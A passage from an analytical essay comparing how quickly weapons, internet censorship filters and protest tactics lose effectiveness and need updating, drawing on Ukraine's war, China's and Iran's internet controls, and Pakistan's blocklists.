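An opponent's countermeasures usually affect only some parts of a weapon. The parts that lost effectiveness fastest in Ukraine either received signals, like radio links and satellite guidance, or had to predict what the opponent would do, like the software that directs an interceptor towards a missile. Jamming a JDAM guided bomb does not weaken its explosive. Mines and gun barrels have no signal to jam, so they mostly wear out physically, and an army can replace them with identical ones.

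Armies sometimes respond to jamming by going back to older designs. In January 2024 Ukraine's military command asked its allies for M26 rockets, which are unguided, so jamming has no effect on them. Each scatters bomblets over a wide area and can hit something even when the aim is poor. A crude weapon can therefore stay effective against a capable opponent longer than a sophisticated one, which weakens the idea that competing with another military always requires constant updates. But Ukraine asked for the M26 as an alternative to guided rockets, which it kept using, and bomblets are a poor choice when the target is small or near one's own troops.

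A weapon can also stop being useful without deteriorating. For a story carried by ABC News, the Associated Press visited an air defence crew outside Kyiv whose heavy machine guns were in working order. But Russia had begun using jet drones that flew too high and too fast for them, and updating the guns would not have helped much.

Designers can keep a weapon effective for longer by making it less dependent on signals that an opponent can jam. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* describes attack drones that receive their commands through a fibre-optic cable, which a radio jammer cannot affect. It also describes a drone that can finish an attack on a target chosen by a human even if it loses contact. Britain's Storm Shadow missile compares the ground below with a stored map as well as using GPS. None of these weapons is safe from every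 countermeasure. Air defences can still shoot down a Storm Shadow, and software that has to recognise a target gives the opponent something new to deceive.

Ukraine's assessments, reported in the Sun Journal, found that nearly 90% of the GBU-39s it dropped, which are small American guided bombs, hit their targets. Ukraine first received the bomb in November 2023 and finished the assessments by April 2024, so the record covers five months at most, which is too short to show that the bomb is an exception to rapid ageing. Ukrainian officials expected weapons that were effective at the time to become much less effective within a year. A ground-launched version of the bomb had already proved ineffective, partly because of jamming.

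Some military software lasts much longer. Richard Murray, an engineering professor who co-chaired a Pentagon study of software, told the House Armed Services Committee that some of the code in an F-22 fighter should stay there for a decade or more, while much of the rest needs regular updates. He said nobody should change flight control code, in particular, every day. That code deals with how the aircraft behaves in the air, which an opponent can do very little to change.

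### Fighting a war and deterring one

All the short intervals above come from a war in progress. Testimony at the same congressional hearing described much slower updates in peacetime. Patt complained that planning, testing and delivering a new block of software for the F-35, a newer American fighter, can take years. Getting permission to run new software on military networks can take months or years more. Ellen Lord, a former head of Pentagon purchasing, said that software specialists avoid working for the department because so much of its software is 10, 20 or 30 years old. The witnesses were criticizing the department, but their testimony is also evidence that a leading military can go years without major updates to important systems as long as it isn't fighting a peer.

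An air defence can also deter an attack with a lower interception rate than it would need to protect a city in war. One that stops one missile in six leaves most of a city's targets exposed. But RUSI argues that in an attack on NATO, Russia would have to be sure of disabling particular targets early. Since Patriot tends to stop either all of a group of missiles or none, Russian planners could not be sure of success by sending a few extra. RUSI makes this argument only about missile defence, and it assumes a cautious attacker with few chances to try again. In Ukraine, Russia can strike the same target repeatedly until something gets through.

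Like an unused cyber weapon, a stored shell or bomb may keep its initial effect for the first weeks of a war. A government has less reason to keep updating its weapons if it expects any war to be short, or hopes to deter one by threatening the damage they could do in those weeks.

A government at peace cannot easily tell whether its frozen weapons have fallen below the threshold. Until Ukraine used them, many Western guided weapons had never faced an opponent that could jam GPS as Russia does. Rivals can learn from wars they are not fighting. One Ukrainian official told the Washington Post that Russia was definitely sharing what it learned with China, and that China was watching the war anyway. A rival could therefore know that a weapon no longer works before its owner does, and deterrence would fail before combat had given the owner any warning.

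If war then came, weapons could go from needing updates every few years to every few weeks, and this could happen faster than a government could recruit and train engineers. Even with an experienced workforce and several years of practice, Ukraine's manufacturers needed months to build new interceptors in large numbers. A regime that deters its neighbours with weapons it does not update might need few military engineers in an ordinary year, perhaps no more than it needs for its police. But it would be unwise to dismiss them unless it was confident that no war would come.

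## Why old and crude tools may be enough against unarmed people

An internet filter that one person in ten can get past may still do all that a government wants, whereas an artillery shell that misses nine times in ten is hardly worth firing. A regime that only has to keep most people from acting together can accept tools that a skilled minority can get around. It can also fall back on crude tools that affect everyone, without having to identify targets. Such tools are hard to evade, so they may still work well without updates.

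### A filter that only has to stop most people

The best evidence for a low threshold comes from an experiment on China's internet filter. For *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2018) recruited 1,807 undergraduates at two universities in Beijing and set aside 331 who already used circumvention tools, which let people reach blocked parts of the internet. They gave a randomly chosen two thirds of the rest a free 18-month subscription to a premium tool that normally cost $25 a month and took less than a minute to set up.

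Only 55% of students who received the circumvention tool and no other encouragement activated it. By comparison, 86% of the students who won a free subscription to a Chinese video service at the same time activated that subscription within a week. About a quarter of those who activated the circumvention tool then made little use of it, and fewer than 5% of the active users regularly read foreign news. Together, these shares imply that at most about 2% of students with free access became regular readers of blocked news sites.

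Fear doesn't seem to explain this. The students knew that the tool logged their browsing, and most of the study's participants still used it to look at pornography. Chen and Yang concluded that students had underestimated the value of uncensored news.

When few people want what a censor blocks, even an old filter remains largely effective, because its age hardly matters to people who aren't trying to get past it.

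Margaret Roberts, a political scientist who studies Chinese censorship, calls controls that rely on this indifference "friction". In The Monkey Cage's *China is weaponizing online distraction* (2018), she described friction as censorship through inconvenience, which makes information harder to find without making the censorship obvious, as when a page loads slowly. In *Censored* (2018), she argued that censorship can be very effective even when it is easy to evade. According to *Resilience to Online Censorship* (2020), people resist censorship only if they know about it, have a reason to seek the information, and have the means to get round the block. A government can therefore leave ways round its blocks open for a while if it keeps few people aware of the censorship and few interested in the information.

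Some holes in China's filter are probably deliberate. According to Chen and Yang, the government could thoroughly disrupt circumvention tools but chooses not to on most days, presumably because many businesses rely on them.

### When people suddenly want to get through

However, small incentives can quickly raise demand for blocked information. Chen and Yang sent some of the students newsletters about foreign news sites for two months, which had little effect on what the students read. Over the next two months, they ran four quizzes, each paying $2.50 for a correct answer that students could find on the front page of the Chinese edition of the New York Times. Students who had activated the tool went from reading almost none of the paper to reading it for 5.6 minutes a week. They kept reading after the payments stopped, and about 23% of the encouraged group later renewed the tool with their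 own money.

The reading made them more sceptical of the government and more likely to plan to leave for graduate school abroad, but no more likely to plan to protest. They also passed on some of what they learned. If a student knew about a censored event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it.

Chen and Yang put these results into a simple model of the student population. In the model, free access alone left censorship intact, even when many more students had it. When every student received both access and encouragement, the news eventually reached all of them. The sample came mostly from one elite university, and the experiment ended in April 2017, so the results may not apply to other Chinese citizens or to the present. Still, they suggest that a filter can go from more than adequate one year to inadequate the next without any change in its software.

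A government can accidentally encourage people to evade censorship. On 29 September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong, China suddenly blocked Instagram, which was popular on the mainland and had no close Chinese substitute. Roberts and a co-author tracked posts tagged with mainland locations and found that 53% of users kept using Instagram, which required evading the block. One circumvention tool rose from 1,229th to sixth among iPhone downloads in a day. About six times as many people in China as usual joined Twitter, which the government had blocked since 2009. By a rough estimate, between 8 and 16 million people were evading the block to use Instagram.

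Most of the people using circumvention tools wanted entertainment, but they moved quickly from pictures of pop stars to banned political material, according to APARC's *China’s Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*, a report of a talk Roberts gave at Stanford. She called crises and sudden, visible censorship the "Achilles heel" of this friction-based approach. The effect was probably strong here because China did not punish people for using the tools, and it would be weaker in a country that did.

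Blocking Instagram only meant changing a list, which a clerk can do. Within months, users and providers of circumvention tools were reporting more disruption, and in January 2015 the government reportedly upgraded the filter. Nobody has shown that the rush to keep using Instagram prompted this, but if it did, a simple list change led to work that required engineers.

A regime's threshold also rises in a crisis. China disrupts some of the cheaper circumvention tools during its parliament's annual March meeting, which suggests that it wants a tighter filter at sensitive times. Suppose a filter initially stops 90% of attempts to reach banned material and, in the decay formula, has an adaptation rate of 0.01 a week and no floor. A ministry content with stopping 30% could leave it frozen for about 110 weeks. If a protest movement raised the threshold to 60%, that period would shrink to about 41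 weeks. People would probably adapt faster in a crisis too. Evidence from calm periods, including the Beijing experiment, may therefore exaggerate how long a regime could safely leave a filter alone.

### Cutting everybody off

When filtering isn't enough, a government can disconnect everyone from the internet. Circumvention tools get forbidden traffic past a system that lets other traffic through, so they are of little use when almost nothing gets through. Dissidents also can't avoid a shutdown by looking harmless, because it doesn't depend on distinguishing them from other people. Unguided rockets, which Ukraine has requested, have a similar advantage because they have no guidance signal to jam.

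*Digital protest can spread quickly, yet still be easy to stop* (Askari, 2026) explains why cutting digital communications might be enough to stop a revolt. People who hate a regime often hide it, and join protests only when they learn that many others are doing so. In Iran's revolution of 1979, that knowledge spread through sermons, leaflets and audio cassettes. These were slow, but the Shah's police could not shut them all down. In 2026 a video could reach the whole country in minutes, but only through infrastructure the government controlled. Once the government cut the connection, somebody in Shiraz could still see protests nearby but could hardly find out whether people in Tehran or Mashhad were still on the streets.

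### Iran in 2026

The protests began in late December 2025. Cloudflare's *What we know about Iran’s Internet shutdown* reports that people were initially angry about inflation, food prices and the falling currency, and later demanded a change of regime. The government first disrupted the internet in some regions and imposed digital curfews, according to Filterwatch's *Resilience Amid Isolation in Iran’s 2026 Shutdown* (2026). At 8 p.m. on 8 January, the government cut off the whole country. Prakash's *Iran’s internet shutdown signals a new stage of digital isolation* (2026) reports that an estimated 92 million people lost access, and they had only limited use of phones and text messages.

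The state was also violently suppressing the protests during the blackout. *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026) reported 7,002 confirmed killings by 12 February, with more than 11,730 cases still under investigation. Georgia Tech (2026) dates the national protests from 30 December to 13 January, so they subsided within a week of the blackout. This fits Askari's argument, but because the blackout and the killings happened together, the dates can't show how much each contributed to ending the protests.

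International connections began to return on about 24 January. On 28 February the United States and Israel launched air strikes on Iran, and the government cut the internet again, this time for 88 days, until 26 May. This second shutdown began during a war with foreign states, so it is less direct evidence about repression than the January blackout.

Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka measured both shutdowns from abroad for *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (2026). In the second, the number of machines in Iran that outsiders could detect fell to about 1% of normal. Some of those still detectable were never subject to the cut, because their traffic didn't pass through the gateway where the state enforced it. The count rose slowly in the last weeks, but the researchers found no matching improvement in real connections. The shutdown therefore showed no clear sign of weakening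 over almost three months.

These measurements could easily miss individuals who got around the blackout. *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (Digital Impact Lab, 2026) quotes a user who recalled that every gigabyte through a virtual private network (VPN), a common circumvention tool, had cost a fortune. The user would switch it on for a minute, load as many posts as possible and switch it off, and sometimes went four or five days offline to afford more. At such prices, the blackout could restrict internet use without blocking every connection.

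Many other governments use similar tools. Rosson and Anthonio counted at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024. They linked 125 to armed conflict and 64 to protests. The total includes blocks on single platforms, so it doesn't measure how often governments cut access completely, which is the crudest option.

### What a shutdown costs

The fact-checking group FactNameh estimated that Iran's second internet shutdown cost its economy about $40 million a day, which would come to about $3.5 billion over 88 days. The daily estimate appears in *From War to Sovereignty* (2026) by IODA, a Georgia Tech project that monitors internet outages. About 10 million Iranians depended on the digital economy, and online retail collapsed.

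Most governments reconnect much sooner. The Internet Society's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026) reports that 83.1% of national shutdowns lasted a day or less, and the longest lasted 102 days. By contrast, still-active blocks on particular services had a median age of more than 900 days. Cost is a likely reason for the difference, but many shutdowns are short because their purpose is brief. Some governments cut the internet for a few hours to stop students from cheating in exams. An old block may also run on recently updated software. China has blocked Facebook for many years, but its engineers could have rebuilt the filter several times.

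A government can sustain a crude measure such as an internet shutdown for longer if the people it hurts live apart from the people the government depends on. Ethiopia's shutdown in Tigray lasted about 819 days during a civil war, and India's in Jammu and Kashmir lasted more than 550 days. A regime that fears unrest in its capital doesn't have this option, because its officials, banks and richer supporters are there too.

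Iran has tried to spare its supporters with exemptions. In April 2026 it introduced "Internet Pro", which gave officials and approved businesses internet access that others lacked. Iranians already called phone lines exempt from filtering "white SIM cards". The Digital Impact Lab found users asking why some institutions needed to stay online if security required cutting everyone off. Two of those posts looked coordinated, so they are weak evidence of how many people were angry. Still, exemptions make it harder for a government to present a shutdown as a shared sacrifice.

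Letting selected services through may also make a shutdown easier to get around. Iran did this during the war with Israel in June 2025, and digital rights groups reported that people got round that shutdown with VPNs and other tools, according to IODA's *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026). This suggests that a complete cut guarantees a high level of blocking but is very expensive, while a selective one is cheaper but leaves permitted traffic that people can imitate or exploit. A regime that wants the cheaper kind would again need engineers to respond as people adapt.

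Cutting the electricity is an even cruder tool and would do even more damage. In September 2026 an Iranian deputy minister said the government would have to do this in a crisis if Starlink satellite terminals became widespread. A power cut would also stop hospitals, banks, water pumps and much of the state itself.

Internet shutdowns can provoke people as well as isolate them. Friction works best when it goes unnoticed, and a shutdown is obvious to everyone. Governments seem aware of this, since they publicly acknowledged only a third of the protest-related shutdowns in 2025. China's 2014 Instagram block is a reason to expect that sudden cuts teach people to prepare for the next one, although Iran punishes some forms of evasion more severely than China did then.

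Coarse tools also need people to carry them out, but the number varies greatly. In 2019 Iran's internet providers disconnected at different times and by different methods. By 2026 the state could discard traffic at a central gateway, which cut off separately run networks almost at once without any action by their staff, so far fewer people were in a position to refuse. But a blackout can't clear a street, and Iran still needed armed men willing to kill thousands of people. If automated weapons took over that job, they could probably still be used in the crudest way during a long freeze on updates, provided the machines kept running, because firing on an unarmed crowd doesn't require new software.

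### Whether the fallback shows that the filter can stay frozen

Iran's government kept changing both its internet filter and its methods of shutting down the internet, so its record doesn't support the idea that a regime that can always cut the internet no longer needs to update its filter.

IODA found that Iran's method differed in each of four internet shutdowns. In 2019 Iranian networks mostly stopped announcing their routes to the rest of the world. In 2022 the government cut only mobile networks, at night, for about two weeks. In 2025 it left the routes in place but blocked traffic, except for approved services. The January 2026 shutdown was more severe and apparently rushed, since it also took down the domestic network and the privileged SIM cards that had kept working in 2025. Approved domestic services began to recover only after ten days.

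Some of these changes may have required only new settings on existing equipment, but the domestic network and the system of tiered access were substantial engineering projects. Iran had little need of them to defeat evasion, because the 2019 method already stopped nearly all traffic. The later methods mainly reduced the damage from disconnection by keeping businesses, government services or favoured users online. An owner can therefore want engineers even when a tool is as effective as ever, because using it does the owner too much harm. The decay formula omits this reason, which matters more for coarse tools than for precise ones.

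Iran's internet filter seems even less able to work without updates. It blocks YouTube, X, Telegram and Instagram, but the authorities admit that the vast majority of Iranians reach such sites through VPNs, according to Noovo Info's *Accès internet* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report. That is far more people than the skilled minority that a low threshold was supposed to allow for. The government did not accept this, and in 2022 it blocked internet protocols to keep people from using circumvention technology. In June 2026, Habibinia reported in *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks* that users found Instagram and TikTok extremely difficult to reach, even with various VPNs, after the government restored connections that year.

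Iran updated its filter and still had to shut down the internet. This is evidence that the filter failed in a crisis, but not that it failed because it was old. The January blackout also disrupted phone calls and domestic messaging services, which even a perfect filter on foreign websites would have left working, so more frequent updates to the filter could not have replaced the shutdown.

A different regime could instead stop updating its filter, let most people read what they liked in quiet years, and disconnect them whenever protests grew. At Iran's estimated daily cost, five days of disconnection a year would cost about $200 million. A frightened ruler might gladly pay that to get rid of engineers he didn't trust. But he wouldn't fully control the number of days. The students in Chen and Yang's study became lastingly more critical of their government after a few months of reading foreign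 news. If a whole population reacted the same way as the filter became less effective, the ruler might face more protests and have to cut the internet more often and for longer.

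## How often internet censors revise their filters

Researchers can test an internet filter remotely by trying to reach blocked addresses and noting when the result changes. Outsiders have therefore measured updates to censorship better than updates to any other form of repression. Most of these measurements are of China. No government appears to have stopped updating its filter so that outsiders could measure how it became less effective over time.

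### What a filter does

To open a website, a browser looks up the site's numerical address, connects to it and sends the site's name. In China, machines on the networks that link the country to the rest of the world read these messages and check the names against blocklists. *GFWeb* (Hoang, Dalek and colleagues, 2024) explains that the machines answer a forbidden lookup with a false address, and break off a forbidden connection by sending both ends forged instructions to close it. The filter can also block numerical addresses outright. People respond by using relays, which are computers outside the filter that fetch blocked pages for them. The censors look for relays to block, while the relays' operators, some of them volunteers and some with foreign funding, set up new ones and disguise the traffic.

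Once someone has found a relay, censors can block it by adding it to a list, but they usually have to change the filter's rules or code to recognise a new way of disguising traffic.

### Relays that anyone could look up

Fifield and Tsai (2016), in *Censors' Delay in Blocking Circumvention Proxies*, measured how long censors took to block Tor relays that should have been easy to block. Tor is a free network that hides who is visiting which website. Its browser comes with a few built-in relays, and anyone can read their addresses in the published code. From December 2015 to June 2016, Fifield and Tsai tried to connect to these relays every 20 minutes from two locations in China, one in Iran and one in the United States. The American connections showed whether an unresponsive relay was blocked or switched off. The relays disguised their traffic to keep censors from identifying them, so the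 censors probably had to get the addresses from Tor's own publications.

China blocked five batches of new Tor relays 7, 2, 18, 11 and 36 days after their public release. The addresses had appeared earlier in Tor's public list of planned changes, in one case 57 days before the block. All the relays in a batch became unreachable within the same 20 minutes, always on a weekday between about 10:40 a.m. and 5 p.m. China time. Fifield and Tsai suspect that a person found the addresses after an unpredictable delay, and that an automatic process then loaded them into the filter.

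Five blocks is a small sample, but if blocks came at random times, the chance of all five falling within a nine-to-six working week would be about one in 700. A program scheduled to run in office hours could produce the same pattern, though it would not explain why the delays varied so much. The censors also missed four relays that were included only in Tor's Android app.

Iran blocked none of the relays in five months. *Detecting Censor Detection* (Fifield, Tsai and Zhong, 2017) extended the tests to about a year and still found no blocking there. However, its main test checked only whether a connection could be opened. In Kazakhstan, it found that censors let the connection open and then interfered with the Tor traffic inside it, and Iran could have done something similar. Iran had also used other methods against Tor, such as slowing traffic down. Still, its censors seem to have passed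 up a very easy change to their blocklist. Fifield and Tsai could only guess why many censors did this. One guess was that Tor carried too little traffic to bother with, which would be an example of a low threshold.

### From clerks to software

The longer study also found that China changed its method. In September 2016, the censors blocked all but two of a batch of new relays, and one of those two had been offline that day. This suggests that the censors had been running the browser and noting which addresses it contacted, which a clerk with written instructions could do.

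From October, China blocked new relays before Tor had released the browser version that contained them. To test whether a person or a program was reading Tor's code, Fifield and colleagues added two relays to it but marked one as a comment, which a program would skip and a human reader would notice. China blocked only the uncommented relay. Tor removed the comment mark on 2 December, and China blocked the second relay two days later.

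Even with the program, five relays that Tor added to its code on 6 October stayed open for about two weeks. But the program probably changed which workers the censors needed. Somebody previously had to examine every new version of the browser, whereas an engineer could now leave the program running until Tor changed the format of the file. This kind of automation replaces a clerk's regular work with an engineer's occasional work, so the censor could be updating its list constantly without changing its code.

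In the same month, China began to block whole machines. Until then it had blocked only individual ports, the numbered entrances where a machine accepts connections, and Tor's relay operators had restored blocked machines by opening other ports. Fifield and colleagues began opening new ports systematically with a release in mid-September, and the censors responded about five weeks later. However, some of the same machines had already returned on new ports in March, and from then the censors took seven months to make what was probably a rule change.

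Censors can revise their filters within days. Fifield and colleagues summarise earlier research on VPN Gate, a circumvention service that launched in 2014. China blocked its central directory after three days, and a day later was automatically collecting and blocking its servers' addresses. The operators shut out the machine collecting the addresses, so the censors collected them from several places. The operators then mixed unrelated addresses into their list to make China block innocent machines. Six days later, the censors were checking that each address belonged to VPN Gate before blocking it. Engineers had apparently written or adapted software several times in roughly two weeks. The blocking also stopped for about four days during this period, for reasons unknown to outsiders.

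Priority may explain the difference between the two cases. In June 2016, the disguise that Tor recommended had only about 20,000 simultaneous users worldwide. If the censors thought so few users unimportant, their delays reflect how little they cared about Tor and are weak evidence of how fast they could have moved.

### Lists that go out of date

*Topics of Controversy* (Weinberg, Sharif and colleagues, 2017) describes two extremes. China blocks sites within hours of their becoming newsworthy and unblocks them just as quickly when public attention fades. Pakistan's crackdown on pornography halved consumption, but the remaining half moved to sites the censors had missed, and the censors did not update their list. Both descriptions come from the paper's introduction and rest on earlier research, so they are weaker evidence than the timed tests on Tor.

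Weinberg and colleagues measured how blocklists and similar lists age. They examined 758,191 web pages from 22 lists and found that pages on controversial topics tended to disappear much sooner than other pages. A blocklist can therefore become outdated even if nobody tries to evade it, because the banned material moves or vanishes.

*The Anatomy of Web Censorship in Pakistan* (Nabi, 2013) started from 597 addresses that Pakistan's telecommunications regulator had sent to internet providers in 2010. Removing duplicates and individual YouTube videos left 429. By 2013, 122 of these were offline, mostly sites that had offered ways round the blocks. Of the other 307, 115 were open and 192 were still blocked, so after three years fewer than half of the 429 entries were still blocking a working site.

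While Nabi was running his tests, Pakistan replaced the filtering at separate internet providers with a central system. He repeated the tests and found 184 of the 307 sites blocked, so a large code change had almost no effect on which sites on this list people could reach. In its published requirements for a national filter, the government had required blocklists to be stored in a database outside the filtering equipment. This design lets staff change what the filter blocks without changing how it works. The new system reportedly came from Netsweeper, a Canadian company, so Pakistan may have needed few engineers of its own even for the replacement.

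The crackdown that Weinberg and colleagues mention was probably a November 2011 order that, according to The Express Tribune, required providers in Pakistan to block the 1,000 most-visited pornographic sites. That could have been enough to halve consumption, but the authorities evidently wanted more, since Dawn's *Rudderless* reports a later campaign to block over 400,000 sites.

The Pakistani case probably exaggerates how fast a political blocklist would lose its effect. People blocked from one pornographic site can easily substitute another, but people who want to hear a particular exiled politician can't substitute a site just because the censors don't know about it. The politician can move to a new web address, but then has to tell followers where it is, and the censors can find out too.

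### Repairs to China's filter

The *GFWeb* study tested more than a billion website names against China's filter between February 2022 and September 2023, and retested the blocked ones every day. Hoang and colleagues found that the censors had fixed two faults that earlier researchers had described.

Some blocking patterns were too broad. The pattern for Tor's website, torproject.org, also blocked mentorproject.org, because it matched any name that ended in the same letters. The censors later added a dot to nine of the ten patterns that had wrongly blocked the most sites, which prevented such errors. This one-character change made the filter less harmful to bystanders but no harder to evade. Iran's later methods of shutting down the internet were likewise shaped more by the damage that blocking caused than by evasion.

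The second fault was that the filter could miss a forbidden name when the message arrived in pieces and out of order. By the end of the study, it could reassemble the pieces. This was probably a code change, and it closed a way past the filter. Some of these repairs may have happened before the tests began, so we can't tell from them how long the faults lasted.

Hoang and colleagues also observed a new behavior in which the filter could silently discard all further traffic between the two machines for up to 350 seconds. This affected about 1,000 names, mostly belonging to Google or related to circumvention tools. They suggest that it may be a response to programs that automatically probe the filter for gaps. If so, the censors changed their software to slow their opponents' learning, which means reducing the adaptation rate in the decay formula.

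The list changed far more often. In April 2023, China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI. Around that time, the filter began to block well-known AI sites such as ChatGPT's, and it then blocked many names containing "GPT".

Old entries seem to stay on the filter for a long time. On two of its three main lists, more than half the names remained blocked for at least three months. Hoang and colleagues could sort fewer than 8% of more than a million blocked names by subject, because many of the sites no longer existed or were empty. These findings fit poorly with the claim that China removes entries as soon as public attention fades. The earlier research behind that claim may have looked at news stories and search terms, which come and go faster than website names. A censor has little reason to delete a dead entry, because blocking an empty site does no harm.

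### When the internet changes

A filter can also become less effective when engineers elsewhere improve the internet for everybody. QUIC, a newer way for browsers to connect to websites, became a standard in 2021. One estimate put its share of web requests at over 30% by 2024. QUIC encrypts even the first message of a connection, which names the website. Anybody watching the connection can work out the key to that message, but a filter needs new software to do so.

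China began blocking QUIC connections by website name on 7 April 2024, about three years after QUIC was standardized, according to Zohaib, Zao and colleagues in *Exposing and Circumventing SNI-based QUIC Censorship of the Great Firewall of China*. As of June 2025, they knew of no other country that could do this.

Other governments used cruder methods. In March 2022, two years before China introduced its more selective method, Russia blocked essentially all ordinary web connections that used the standard version of QUIC. This didn't require decryption and may have taken only a rule change. The disruption was tolerable because browsers can usually fall back on an older kind of connection. In December 2024, Uzbekistan blocked only QUIC connections with an additional feature that hides the website's name. Governments can therefore save engineering work by filtering coarsely, as well as by shutting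 down the internet entirely.

China's new QUIC filter soon became less effective. In September 2024, five months after the filter appeared, Google's Chrome browser started sending first messages too large to fit in one packet, the unit in which data crosses the internet, and the filter could not reassemble them. Engineers had already added that ability to the older filter for ordinary connections, but not to the new one. As with automatic repairs to phone software, users did not have to learn a countermeasure. The new filter also blocked a smaller share of connections when traffic was heavy, because decrypting so many messages takes a lot of computing power.

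The censors needed another new ability to block fully encrypted traffic, which looks like random data from beginning to end. Hoang and colleagues cite earlier studies that recorded China's filter cutting off relays that used such traffic, so the censors had this ability by 2024 at the latest. Unlike QUIC, this disguise exists largely to defeat filters, so the censors were responding to an opponent when they blocked it.

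### Which changes needed engineers

None of these studies sorted the changes by the kind of work they required, so the table's classification is inferred from what the filters did.

| Country and date | What changed | Kind of change | How fast or how often | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2014 | Blocked VPN Gate, then built software to collect and check its addresses | List, then code | First block after 3 days, several code changes in about two weeks | Fifield and colleagues |
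| China, 2015–16 | Blocked Tor's built-in relays | List | 2 to 36 days after release | Fifield and Tsai |
| China, October 2016 | Read relay addresses automatically and blocked whole machines | Code and rule | Once each in about a year of tests | Fifield and colleagues |
| China, by September 2023 | Corrected broad patterns and reassembled split messages | Rule and code | Dates unknown | Hoang and colleagues |
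| China, April 2024 | Blocked QUIC connections by website name | Code | About three years after the standard | Zohaib and colleagues |
| Iran, 2015–16 | No visible block on Tor's built-in relays | None seen | None in five months | Fifield and Tsai |
| Pakistan, 2010–13 | Kept an ageing list, then installed a central filter | Mostly frozen list, then code | One new system in about three years | Nabi |
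| Russia, March 2022 | Blocked standard QUIC connections | Probably rule | Within about a year of the standard | Zohaib and colleagues |

Most changes made within hours or days are changes to blocklists. The fastest reported action is the deletion of individual posts on Weibo, a Chinese social network, which doesn't alter the filter. Research that Fifield and Tsai cite found that 30% of the posts that censors deleted were gone within half an hour and 90% within a day. The people who do this work need political judgement and clear instructions, but they don't have to maintain the software.

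Code changes were much rarer in these records, appearing in 2014, in 2016, by 2023 and in 2024. These dates don't establish how often China's engineers work on the filter, because each study watched only a small part of it and none watched it continuously from 2014 to 2024. Tests also miss changes that don't affect their results, such as new software to handle more traffic. Documents leaked from Geedge, a Chinese company that sells filtering systems to other governments, give a rare inside view of such work.

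The VPN Gate case is the clearest evidence that censorship needs engineers as well as clerks, especially when the other side has started to automate. A list of known servers would have been out of date within days, and the censors kept up only because they had engineers who could write new software at once. Without them, clerks could still have added addresses by hand, but volunteers might have supplied new servers faster than the clerks could find them.

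### The pace compared with war

Drones and their radios in Ukraine typically last a few weeks to a few months before they need an update, and China takes that long or less to block Tor relays. But the closest military equivalent to adding a relay to a blocklist is a drone operator switching to another radio frequency, and neither requires an engineer.

Comparing code changes gives a different result. Ukraine had improved guidance for its jammed bombs within about three months, whereas China took about three years to filter QUIC by website name. Although China is probably the most capable censor in the world, it left that gap open far longer than an army under fire could have. The exception is VPN Gate, where China's programmers moved at least as fast as anyone in Ukraine.

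The measurements support the claim that repression needs less frequent updates than war, but only for code changes and only when the army is fighting. In peacetime, censors may update their software more often than armies do. Major updates to a fighter jet's software can take years, while China's filter visibly changed at least twice in 2024 in its handling of the QUIC protocol alone.

A reaction time also doesn't show how often filters need updating, because censors may act long before they have to. An army soon suffers if it doesn't fix shells that miss their targets. But a censorship office may block a relay with a few thousand users because blocking relays is its job, whether or not the government would have noticed if it hadn't. In that case, the frequency of updates reflects the office's staff and budget more than the regime's needs.

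### Whether a slower censor would have lost control

Some gaps in these filters lasted long enough to provide a weak test of whether a government must close them quickly to stay in power. Based on the dates Fifield and Tsai recorded, at least one newly released Tor relay was reachable from China on about 74 of the 169 days between mid-December 2015 and 1 June 2016. Someone who kept Tor Browser up to date could have got through almost half the time without searching for a private relay. The Communist Party stayed in power despite this gap, and despite three years in which its filter could not read the website names in QUIC connections. Iran's government also stayed in power while leaving the same Tor relays open.

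None of these gaps is equivalent to a filter that is no longer updated. China's filter has several layers, and a site missing from one layer's list may still be on another's. More than 7,000 domain names were on all three of the main lists that Hoang and colleagues measured. Complete failures have been too short to have much political effect. On 27 March 2016, Google's services became reachable from China for an hour and three quarters, which is hardly enough time for people to notice, let alone organise.

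The evidence lacks a case in which a government left its filter's code unchanged for several years, including during a political crisis, without shutting off the internet. Even such a case would be hard to interpret, because the government would also have police, informers and state media. If the government survived, the old filter might have been good enough, or it might never have mattered much.

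Research on people who get round China's filter makes the filter's political importance even harder to judge. *Understanding the "Airport" Censorship Circumvention Ecosystem in China* (Habib, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,667 people who regularly evade the filter, conducted between October 2024 and January 2025. Of these, 55% used commercial relay services, known in China as "airports". Those who used only these services typically paid about $2.80 a month. The researchers found 3,431 such services in operation, so years of updates to the filter have clearly not closed the market. The survey can't show how many people in China evade the filter, because its respondents came from online communities devoted to circumvention.

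Besides filtering, the state puts pressure on this market by frequently shutting down sellers, who operate inside China and often accept payment through ordinary Chinese payment apps. Many sellers also censor their own customers, presumably to attract less attention from the police. Habib and colleagues tested 15 services and found that 12 blocked sites about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, and nine blocked overseas news outlets. Someone who has paid to get past the national filter may therefore still be unable to read the pages that most worry the government, without any work by the government's engineers.

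A regime that stopped updating its filter could keep up this pressure as long as the sellers lived within reach of its police. It would have much less power over volunteers abroad, who could keep improving their software while the filter stayed the same.

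## How protesters and police surveillance respond to each other

Protesters have to test their tactics on the police in person, which is riskier than probing an internet filter, and then persuade a crowd to adopt the ones that work. Street tactics might therefore change more slowly than circumvention tools, although the police may not need engineers to respond to new ones.

### New tactics in the US civil rights movement

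McAdam (1983), in *Tactical Innovation and the Pace of Insurgency*, studied the pace of the black civil rights movement in the United States between 1955 and 1970, measuring its activity by coding story summaries in the New York Times Index. When activists introduced a new tactic, such as the sit-in, activity jumped, stayed high for a while, and then declined until they found another. McAdam argued that people without institutional power need tactics that make up for their weakness, but that each tactic helps only temporarily because opponents respond "in chess-like fashion".

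The authorities sometimes responded within weeks. The first Freedom Riders, who rode buses through the South to challenge segregation, set out on 4 May 1961, and mobs attacked them in Alabama ten days later. By 24 May, police in Jackson, Mississippi, were quietly arresting riders as they arrived, which avoided more scenes of mob violence. Hundreds more riders came anyway, and in September federal regulators banned segregation in interstate bus stations.

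An effective police response to protest marches in one city did not make the tactic useless everywhere. In Albany, Georgia, the police chief arrested marchers politely and sent them to jails in neighbouring counties, and Martin Luther King left in August 1962 with almost no concessions. Similar marches succeeded the next spring in Birmingham, Alabama, where police used dogs and fire hoses, and business leaders agreed within weeks to desegregate.

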